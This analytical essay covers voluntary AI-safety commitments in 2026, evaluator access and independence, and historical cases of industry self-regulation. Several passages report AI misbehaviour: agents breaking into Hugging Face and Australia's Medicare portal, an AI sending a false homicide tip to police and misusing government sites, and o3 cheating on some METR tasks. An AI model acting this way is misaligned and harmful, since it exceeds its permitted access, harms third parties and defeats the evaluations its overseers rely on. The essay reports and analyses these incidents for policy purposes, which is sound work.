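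Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would "be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the industry (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, noted that this committee had no defined members, timetable or powers, and that no public authority would receive the auditors' reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but didn't say what they would be.

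Within three weeks the administration had taken a harder line on incident reporting. Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had misused government websites. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had created on 4 October, responded that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, calling this "not optional". VandeHei and Allen call this a striking assertion of federal authority so soon after the president had endorsed a voluntary system. The 29 September text does not require companies to report incidents, so the task force would need another source of authority to enforce reporting.

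### The Paris Call

Six governments, ten companies and four civil-society representatives signed the Paris Call on 9 November, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). By the next day, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had nine governments and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI was no longer listed. The text had also changed slightly, and the signatories' urgent priorities now included "verification". Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, SpaceX, the United States and China did not.

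Parts of the declaration, read literally, go beyond self-regulation. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. That would be co-regulation wherever a country has such standards and can enforce them, but the declaration doesn't create any. The developers' own promise to support outside evaluation applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must be consistent with existing arrangements, so a reluctant company would have ample grounds to limit its support.

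The promise most relevant to the summer's incidents is that developers will have a way to stop any model they control, including during training and internal use. Most rules about released products would not have covered the test behind the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them, but they set no date for either.

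### How companies scored on their earlier promises

Both of these agreements resemble older ones, whose record can already be checked. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed up that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Their promises included having outsiders test their models before release, protecting the weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could and couldn't do.

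Researchers later scored all 16 companies on these commitments, using a detailed rubric and only information the companies had made public. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, scored zero.

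A company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights, because the rubric gave credit for disclosure and a careful company may prefer to say little about security. The Forum's members may have scored well because membership encouraged better habits, or because the companies with the largest safety teams were the ones that joined. It is harder to answer the researchers' criticism of the scheme itself, which is that nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their public promises.

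In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more signed later. In its framework, each company was supposed to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework.

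Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit whose director later signed the Paris Call, graded those 12 in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Developers could therefore have improved a lot just by borrowing from one another, which is a fairly good argument for a body like SAFA.

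Nearly all the frameworks had the same gaps. The companies mostly failed to quantify how much risk they would accept or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The missing pause thresholds matter for Sacks's argument, because it is hard to show that a company has failed to stop when it should if it never said when it would. SaferAI's standard is demanding, and other young industries might have scored badly on it too, but the missing thresholds also fall short of a central promise the companies made in Seoul.

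Both exercises graded documents. Only people inside a company, or evaluators with good access, can see whether it follows its framework when a release date is close.

### Pledges that companies weakened or missed

OpenAI promised in July 2023 to use 20% of the computing power it had already secured for work on controlling superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported the following May, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received anything close to that amount. By then the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved it, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups.

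In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and a colleague justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

That April OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The revision also dropped persuasion from the severe risks the company would test for and left it to OpenAI's usage policies.

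The most important change was Anthropic's. Its original policy committed it to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, a third version dropped that unilateral commitment. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors were advancing rapidly. The company instead offered regular risk reports and a public safety plan, and said it would match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts. It would still consider a delay if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

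Kaplan's reasoning is sound as game theory, and the same reasoning led Anthropic to ask for a coordinated pause four months later. But both leading companies have replaced firm promises with ones that depend on what their rivals do. If every developer may follow the least careful one, that developer sets the standard for all of them. Sacks says each company can stop without permission, but these revisions suggest that neither expects to stop for long unless the other does.

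Some companies missed commitments without rewriting them. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the safety documentation about three weeks later, saying the release had been experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI published a draft framework in February but missed its own May deadline for the final version, which appeared in August. Most of these disputes are about what counts as a release or a frontier model, which each company decides for itself.

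Incident reporting has been worse. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, Medicare. It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A few days later, OpenAI published a protocol for reporting incidents and a list of its own incidents, which omitted this one. The company has apologised. It also had not noticed its agents' activity on US government websites until researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found it.

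### Pledges that companies kept

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, as its policy required for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model was that dangerous, though it hadn't established that it was. The filters were a real but modest burden, since they used extra computing power and blocked some harmless questions. Earlier that month, Anthropic had also narrowed the security part of the standard so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights against some of its own employees.

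OpenAI gave up more when it delayed Astra under its own framework. On 28 September the company also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Read the deal*). Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". Along with the year's training pauses, these decisions show that a voluntary framework can change what a company does.

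They don't show that it will do so reliably. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI employees had warned managers that the company wasn't monitoring new models adequately during tests, according to *New York Times* reporting that Görgen summarises. Managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The delay of Astra came after an embarrassing public incident, but a voluntary system also has to work before one, when employees raise warnings like these.

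### METR's access and independence

METR, the evaluator that Amodei named in September, has probably had more access to unreleased models than any other private group. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it as part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and it became independent in late 2023. It is best known for measuring the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person.

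METR's access has grown unevenly. In early 2023 it tested early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to copy themselves and gather resources, but it didn't have the final model and couldn't retrain it for the tests. METR had about three weeks with o3 before OpenAI released it in April 2025, and reported that the model tried to cheat in 1% to 2% of its attempts at tasks. For GPT-5 that August, OpenAI gave METR the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about its training. In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR, to its credit, disclosed that condition, but readers still couldn't know what OpenAI might have removed.

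Amodei's embedded evaluators are supposed to fix this by having a right to publish. In October 2026 METR published a critical review of how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally.

Sacks objected to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it is a nonprofit funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to models and free computing credits. Much of its funding came through the Audacious Project, which gathers donations from many philanthropists. This answers the suspicion that developers buy good reports, but it doesn't fully answer Sacks, because a donor can also be an investor in Anthropic and a policy on payments doesn't cover friendships or past jobs.

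The people involved overlap a good deal. According to 李, the list of possible scientific advisers to SAFA included Barnes and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and now both sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's testing centre. Some people on the list had not yet heard from the working group. So few people can evaluate frontier models that any competent body would probably have similar ties, and an evaluator without them might be easier to fool, even if it were easier to trust.

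Critics on the other side of politics worry less about Anthropic's friends than about METR's lack of power. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Karpf adds that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators who earn much less for similar work alongside its staff will be tempted to apply. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from donors who are also invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares METR to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

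That comparison is unfair in one way, since Enron paid Andersen large fees and the companies METR evaluates pay it nothing. But the point about power seems right. Choosing a different evaluator might satisfy Sacks but would not answer Gyges's objection, because the company could ask the new one to leave too. Long contracts, published in full, would help somewhat, as would a rule against evaluators joining the company for a year or two afterwards.

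### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

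The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with them. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets, and an evaluator's access will always involve some of them. But largely regardless of who is right, anyone else at OpenAI who deals with an outside evaluator now has reason to check with a lawyer first, and the evaluator will learn less.

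OpenAI signed the Paris Call a month later. The call recognises the importance of internal governance with reporting lines "that protect internal researchers". Governments also promise in it to give whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation. A channel to a public authority would be more useful to a researcher in Korbak's position than one that ends with the employer.

### Whether voluntary practice leads to law

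Lina Khan told ABC's *This Week* on 4 October that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure". She compared the White House commitment to what social media companies did a decade ago, when they also said that old laws didn't fit their technology and offered to police themselves. She urged Congress to legislate (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, takes a similar position in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026). He wants AI developers' decisions to serve the public interest.

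Karpf predicts that Amodei's proposals are all open to revision once they get in Anthropic's way. The February change to Anthropic's framework is decent evidence for this. Anthropic gave up its best-known promise when rivals made it hard to keep, though it explained the decision openly and probably believed the explanation.

The best defence of voluntary arrangements is that they can start immediately and give legislators something to copy. "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do," Zuckerberg said of the White House commitment, calling it "a start" (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. This defence is strongest when Congress is deadlocked, as it was in September, because a weak promise may then be the only one available. Londono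 (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the commitment in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions open.

At least one voluntary practice has become law. Companies invented safety frameworks in 2023, and two years later California made them compulsory for the largest developers. A company that breaks a public promise can also face legal risk without any new statute, because it may have deceived its customers. The FTC's inquiry into several AI companies, opened around the end of September, covers possible deception. Khan doubts that the inquiry will achieve much, since the agency's chairman has said that Trump decides what the agency does.

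The federal record on replacing voluntary promises with regulation is poor. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) states that the companies that signed that year intended their promises to last until regulation covered the same issues. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the Biden administration said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. Three years later, the government had another set of voluntary promises, which again included outside testing. Trump cites the industry's "tremendous self-policing" while opposing new regulation. It is hard to say whether the promises delayed a law, because Congress might not have passed one anyway, but they have made it easier for politicians to argue that a law can wait.

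Legislators also need to see how a practice works before they can copy it. The 2023 signatories promised to report publicly on their models, but the auditors' reports under the 2026 commitment go to each company's own board. If those reports stay private, Congress won't know which controls failed or how often. The Paris signatories' public repository would be more useful to legislators, if the signatories build it, but it wouldn't include Google, Meta or SpaceX unless those companies chose to contribute.

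## What the history of industry self-regulation shows

AI developers have been making voluntary promises for about three years. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities and stockbrokers have regulated themselves for decades, long enough for researchers to check whether self-regulation made anyone safer.

Voluntary programmes tend to suffer from free riding and adverse selection. A company free rides when it benefits from its rivals' efforts without making any itself. Adverse selection happens when a programme mostly attracts poor performers, who have the most to gain from a respectable label. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, traces these problems to how an entire industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so no single company bears the full consequences of its own laxity.

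Free riding gets worse as the number of companies in an industry grows. Suppose a safety programme costs each company $10 million, and each company that pays for it earns the industry $30 million of public goodwill, which all the companies share equally. With two companies, each gets back $15 million from its own payment, so both gain by paying. With four, each gets back only $7.5 million and would rather let the others pay. With 180, each gets back about $167,000. A duopoly should therefore have less free riding, just as it should find a pact easier to keep.

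### Chemicals: the Responsible Care programme

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its roughly 180 members to take part. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public considers dangerous or unable to control themselves. The chemical industry was one of these, since the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s.

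*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes an industry association's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have a programme for reducing pollution but set no targets, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but it never did.

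American plants have to report their toxic emissions to the government, which allowed King and Lenox to compare members with non-members. They found that companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. This doesn't prove adverse selection, although it's often cited as proof. Most of the members in 1990 already belonged to the association and had to accept the programme to stay in it. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join in later years or that clean ones left.

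King and Lenox's main finding was that members improved more slowly than non-members, although the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period they studied. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, object that few plants changed their membership, so that test could hardly have detected an effect. They tried to separate the decision to join from a plant's own pollution by looking at the circumstances of the company's other plants. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no reduction in pollution per employee, and in some versions of the analysis membership raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%. They later published an estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by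 about 16%.

The same two researchers reached a much more favourable result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave only 0.66. The gap is a good reason not to rely on the 69%, but even the smaller estimate implied about $180 million a year in avoided losses. One possible explanation for the contrast with pollution is that explosions make the news and hurt the whole industry's reputation, while few people read the database that records somewhat higher emissions.

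Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured that embarrassment in share prices. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one company cost others in the same business about 0.3% of their share price within five days. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%. After the launch, the loss was negligible. This protection came when the company that had the accident was a member, and it covered non-members' shares as much as members', so non-members benefited without joining. Together with the pollution studies, this suggests that the programme did more to improve the industry's reputation than to reduce its emissions.

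### Did outside audits help?

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists impartial checks on compliance among the things that make self-regulation work. The chemical industry added such checks in 2005, when its association began requiring independent auditors to certify every member. Members had to finish their first audits by the end of 2007.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that third-party certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents.

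The most likely reason is that, according to an early draft, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), a company had to show auditors it had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but didn't have to reach any particular level of emissions. The audits that AI developers promised the White House in September have a similar weakness.

Audits of this kind are sometimes useful. The draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, the international standard on which the chemical industry modelled its audits, and both found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Another study of the same standard found no such benefit. Responsible Care may also have had little left to add by 2005, because government rules covered 75% of its original activities in 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

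The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but it doesn't compare them with companies outside the programme, so the industry's own figures can't show whether the programme works.

### Nuclear power: inspections by rival utilities

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Supporters of self-regulation cite INPO more than any other body, and it is much stricter than Responsible Care.

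The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. About 20 inspectors visited each site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (the best) to 5, which meant it had to shut down.

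Once a year INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. The utilities' mutual insurer also saw the grades and charged less to cover better plants. It would probably have considered cancelling the cover of any utility that left INPO, though none ever left.

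INPO showed considerable power at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job, and the owner's response didn't satisfy INPO. INPO's concerns helped prompt the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to shut the plant in 1987. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. But the plant had kept running for more than two years after the first warnings.

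Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard history of INPO, attributes INPO's success to the utilities' shared fate. Barnett and King quote INPO's founding chairman, who told Rees that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Another bad accident anywhere could have closed every reactor in the country. The Price-Anderson Act also gives each reactor operator a direct financial reason to care how carefully the others work, as Reddy explains in an essay on insurance and AI, because every operator must contribute after a major accident at anyone's plant.

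The record since then is good. The oil spill commission credits the industry with far fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. But it is hard to know how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this is a problem for studying concentrated industries in general. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. The case for INPO is plausible, but nobody has tested it as thoroughly as the case for Responsible Care.

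INPO has missed problems too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither INPO nor government inspectors had noticed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether a body the industry funds can be impartial.

### The regulator behind INPO

Utilities also faced what King and Lenox, borrowing from Rees, call the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant, and INPO could tell it where to look. According to the Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, INPO first alerts a utility's managers to anything they must report to the government. If INPO learns of a violation that the utility still hasn't reported, it must make sure the Commission is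 told. INPO can also complain to a utility's board and suspend the utility's membership.

The public never sees INPO's reports. INPO argues that plant workers speak frankly only because their words stay private. That is probably true, but the privacy means outsiders have to trust the regulator to know when something is wrong. Such secrecy is easier to accept when a public authority also inspects the plants.

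The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing could supplement government but never replace it. One of its examples was a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed".

In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) reports that several nuclear startups are balking at joining INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. INPO's demands may be part of the reason. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO's founders accepted this after an accident that threatened all of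 them, an experience the startups have not had.

### Stockbrokers under a public supervisor

American stockbrokers have regulated themselves under the SEC's supervision since the late 1930s. Their regulatory body, now called FINRA, regularly punishes its members, which the chemical association never did.

The system still failed badly in the 1990s, when its main body was the National Association of Securities Dealers, which also owned the Nasdaq stock market. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted odd eighths. Avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several leading shares, including Microsoft, began quoting odd eighths almost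 immediately, and the gap fell by about half.

In 1996 the SEC found that the National Association of Securities Dealers had failed to police its own market, Nasdaq. It had to separate its regulatory arm from the exchange and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits. The association had rules, penalties and a public supervisor, but two professors discovered the problem by studying price records that anyone could buy.

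Misconduct by individual brokers is also easier to study than misconduct in most industries, because FINRA publishes disciplinary histories. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used them to show that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. Publishing the records evidently didn't stop firms from hiring advisers with a history of misconduct.

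### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) remains legally responsible for approving aircraft but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. It does so because manufacturers have most of the experts, which is also the reason people give for letting AI developers test their own models. For a long time this seemed to work well. From February 2009 to April 2018, no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled American airline.

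Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a system called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated it was too high. In each crash the sensor gave a false reading and the pilots couldn't recover. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and the FAA officials responsible for approving the aircraft didn't fully understand the change.

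In 2020, a House of Representatives committee reported that its investigation had found several cases in which Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had known about a problem and not told the agency. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing was trying to catch up with a rival Airbus model, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Describing MCAS as a minor addition helped Boeing avoid a simulator training requirement.

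Despite its power, the FAA didn't prevent any of this because it depended on Boeing for information. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. In late 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of the company employees who act on its behalf and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

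Internal checks can work better if the people making them don't answer to the people responsible for the schedule. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. It then set up a safety system called SUBSAFE. Under this system, the managers responsible for cost and schedule may choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has accepted, and a third group enforces the rules. According to the oil spill commission, the Navy had not lost a certified submarine since. All three groups belong to the Navy, so checkers don't always have to be outsiders, but the Navy, unlike AI developers, wasn't competing to sell a product first.

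### Tobacco's research committee

In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The following month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they promised to put people's health before every other business consideration and to pay for independent research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

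The committee and its successor spent about $300 million over four decades. Industry lawyers chose some of the projects. Some of the research was good science, but much of it had little to do with whether cigarettes cause disease. Meanwhile the companies told the public that this question was still open. American adults smoked more on average in 1963 than when the committee began. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public, and that the research committee had been part of the scheme.

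The companies' shared reputation led them to defend the product together, because no version of it was safe and each year of doubt about the danger brought another year of sales. The car makers' agreement to hold back pollution controls had a similar motive. A shared fate makes companies work together, but not necessarily on safety, since convincing the public that there is no danger may be cheaper than removing it.

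### The pause in recombinant DNA research

The closest precedent for an AI pause comes from biology. In July 1974 eleven leading scientists, headed by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer viruses. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

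The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for more dangerous experiments. They kept a ban on the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned these principles into detailed guidelines and required its grant holders to follow them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including private companies.

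Several things made restraint easy. The field was small, its members knew one another, and scientists have to publish their methods to get credit for a result. Nobody had a product to sell yet, and nobody would fall behind if everyone stopped for a few months. These conditions had changed by 1977, when several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, which was obviously worth a lot of money. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version.

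The moratorium shows that competitors can stop together without a law. It is weaker evidence on whether stopping prevented harm, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared and the NIH soon began to relax its rules.

### Successes that nobody investigates

These cases probably overrepresent failures, because failures attract more scrutiny than successes. Congress held hearings on the 737 MAX, but it doesn't hold them when a manufacturer's own inspectors reject an aircraft part. If 60 out of 100 voluntary programmes work, and researchers or investigators examine half of the failures but only 5% of the successes, they will write up 20 failures and 3 successes. A reader will then conclude that self-regulation fails 87% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

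Other biases can also make self-regulation look more successful than it is. Industries advertise their own programmes, and a failure that nobody can measure may be mistaken for a success. Researchers could show that Responsible Care did little for pollution only because federal law had already forced plants to report their emissions. These cases are therefore a safer guide to how self-regulation works or fails than to how often it works.

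### The conditions for success

The table compares the six cases on five conditions that seem to matter, the last of which is whether members profit by delaying protection. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Members suffer from one another's accidents | Others can check conduct | Penalties | Public authority | Profit from delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Yes, after Bhopal | Emissions, yes | Expulsion, never used | Weak link to the programme | Some | No clear cut in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents |
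| INPO | Strongly | Yes, through peers and the regulator | Grades, insurance costs, suspension | Strong | Little | Probably safer plants |
| Stockbrokers | Somewhat | Yes, through price records | Fines and bans | Strong | Some | Mixed |
| Boeing | Weakly | Poorly | Refusal of approval | Strong on paper | Large | Two crashes |
| Tobacco | In reputation | Poorly | None | Weak | Very large | Deception |
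| Recombinant DNA | Somewhat | Yes, through publication | Loss of grants, from 1976 | Grew over time | Little at first | The pause held |

No single condition is enough. Self-regulation failed at Boeing despite a powerful regulator, and in the tobacco industry despite a shared reputation. INPO came closest to meeting all five conditions, and two or three AI developers would meet rather few of them.

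### Would AI developers be hostages of each other?

In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies, so when one closed a plant the others gained no customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an accident at OpenAI could send business to Anthropic, which advertises its caution. But a company's problems sometimes hurt its rivals too. Barnett and King cite a study of car recalls in which General Motors' shares fell further than Ford's or Chrysler's when either of those two recalled its cars. Anthropic and Meta also had to admit to hacks by their own models soon after OpenAI did, so customers had limited reason to think only one company had a problem.

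Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could test this by tracking the share price after incidents at OpenAI. If it usually falls, the companies have a financial reason to watch over each other. If it rises, one company's accident will hurt the others only when it is serious enough to turn the public or the government against the entire industry. INPO and Responsible Care each began after such an accident. The Hugging Face break-in was alarming but did little lasting damage, so AI developers would need to act on a forecast of harm, as the biologists did.

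### Inspection by a single rival

INPO can inspect plants well because reactors stay in one place and come in a few familiar designs. AI models change every few months, and much of the riskiest work happens inside the company before release. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology noted that there were not yet methods for evaluating severe risks, measures of recursive self-improvement or a supply of certified assessors. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) argues that there is no transparency if only the frontier developers can judge whether safety standards have kept up with their models. The FAA similarly depended on Boeing's judgment of the safety of MCAS.

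Having few firms makes free riding much easier to control, but it makes peer review harder. An inspection team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can borrow experts from 25 other utilities, and a plant manager with a bad grade has to face all of their chief executives. In a duopoly, the only peer is the main competitor. Anthropic's engineers would be inspecting OpenAI's training runs, which lawyers at both companies would dislike. Each company would also have a commercial reason to judge the other harshly, or leniently if the two had reached an understanding. Adding Google would help only a little. Embedded evaluators from outside the industry avoid these conflicts of interest, but they have to learn on the job what an INPO inspector from another plant already knows.

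### Penalties and the threat behind them

An association of two companies can't expel a member without ceasing to exist. It could impose fines if both companies agreed to them in advance, but using fines to enforce a slowdown would increase the antitrust risk. Even the chemical association, with 180 members, was reluctant to punish anyone. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit what trade associations can do.

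The penalty would therefore have to come from somebody else. For utilities, it came partly from their insurer, but some insurers are trying to exclude AI risks from their policies, and no AI insurer has a comparable view of every developer's safety. Cloud companies could refuse to supply computing power to a developer that failed an inspection, though some of them invest in the developers or compete with them. That leaves the government. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford paper that applies lessons from aviation and nuclear power to AI, makes five recommendations to industry bodies and two to national regulators.

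For now, the threat of government action is weak in the United States. Nuclear utilities knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut them down, whereas AI developers face possible fines in California and a president who opposes "robust regulation". Voluntary programmes can also weaken the threat. According to the oil spill commission, electric utilities that had resisted rules on toxic coal ash adopted a voluntary "Action Plan" instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

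### The value of a lead

A utility that took an extra month to repair a valve lost a month's revenue from one plant, but it didn't fall permanently behind, because electricity from a safer plant is as good as any other. An AI developer that waits might never catch up. In this respect, AI developers are more like Boeing in 2011, when it was rushing to answer Airbus, or the laboratories that raced to clone insulin.

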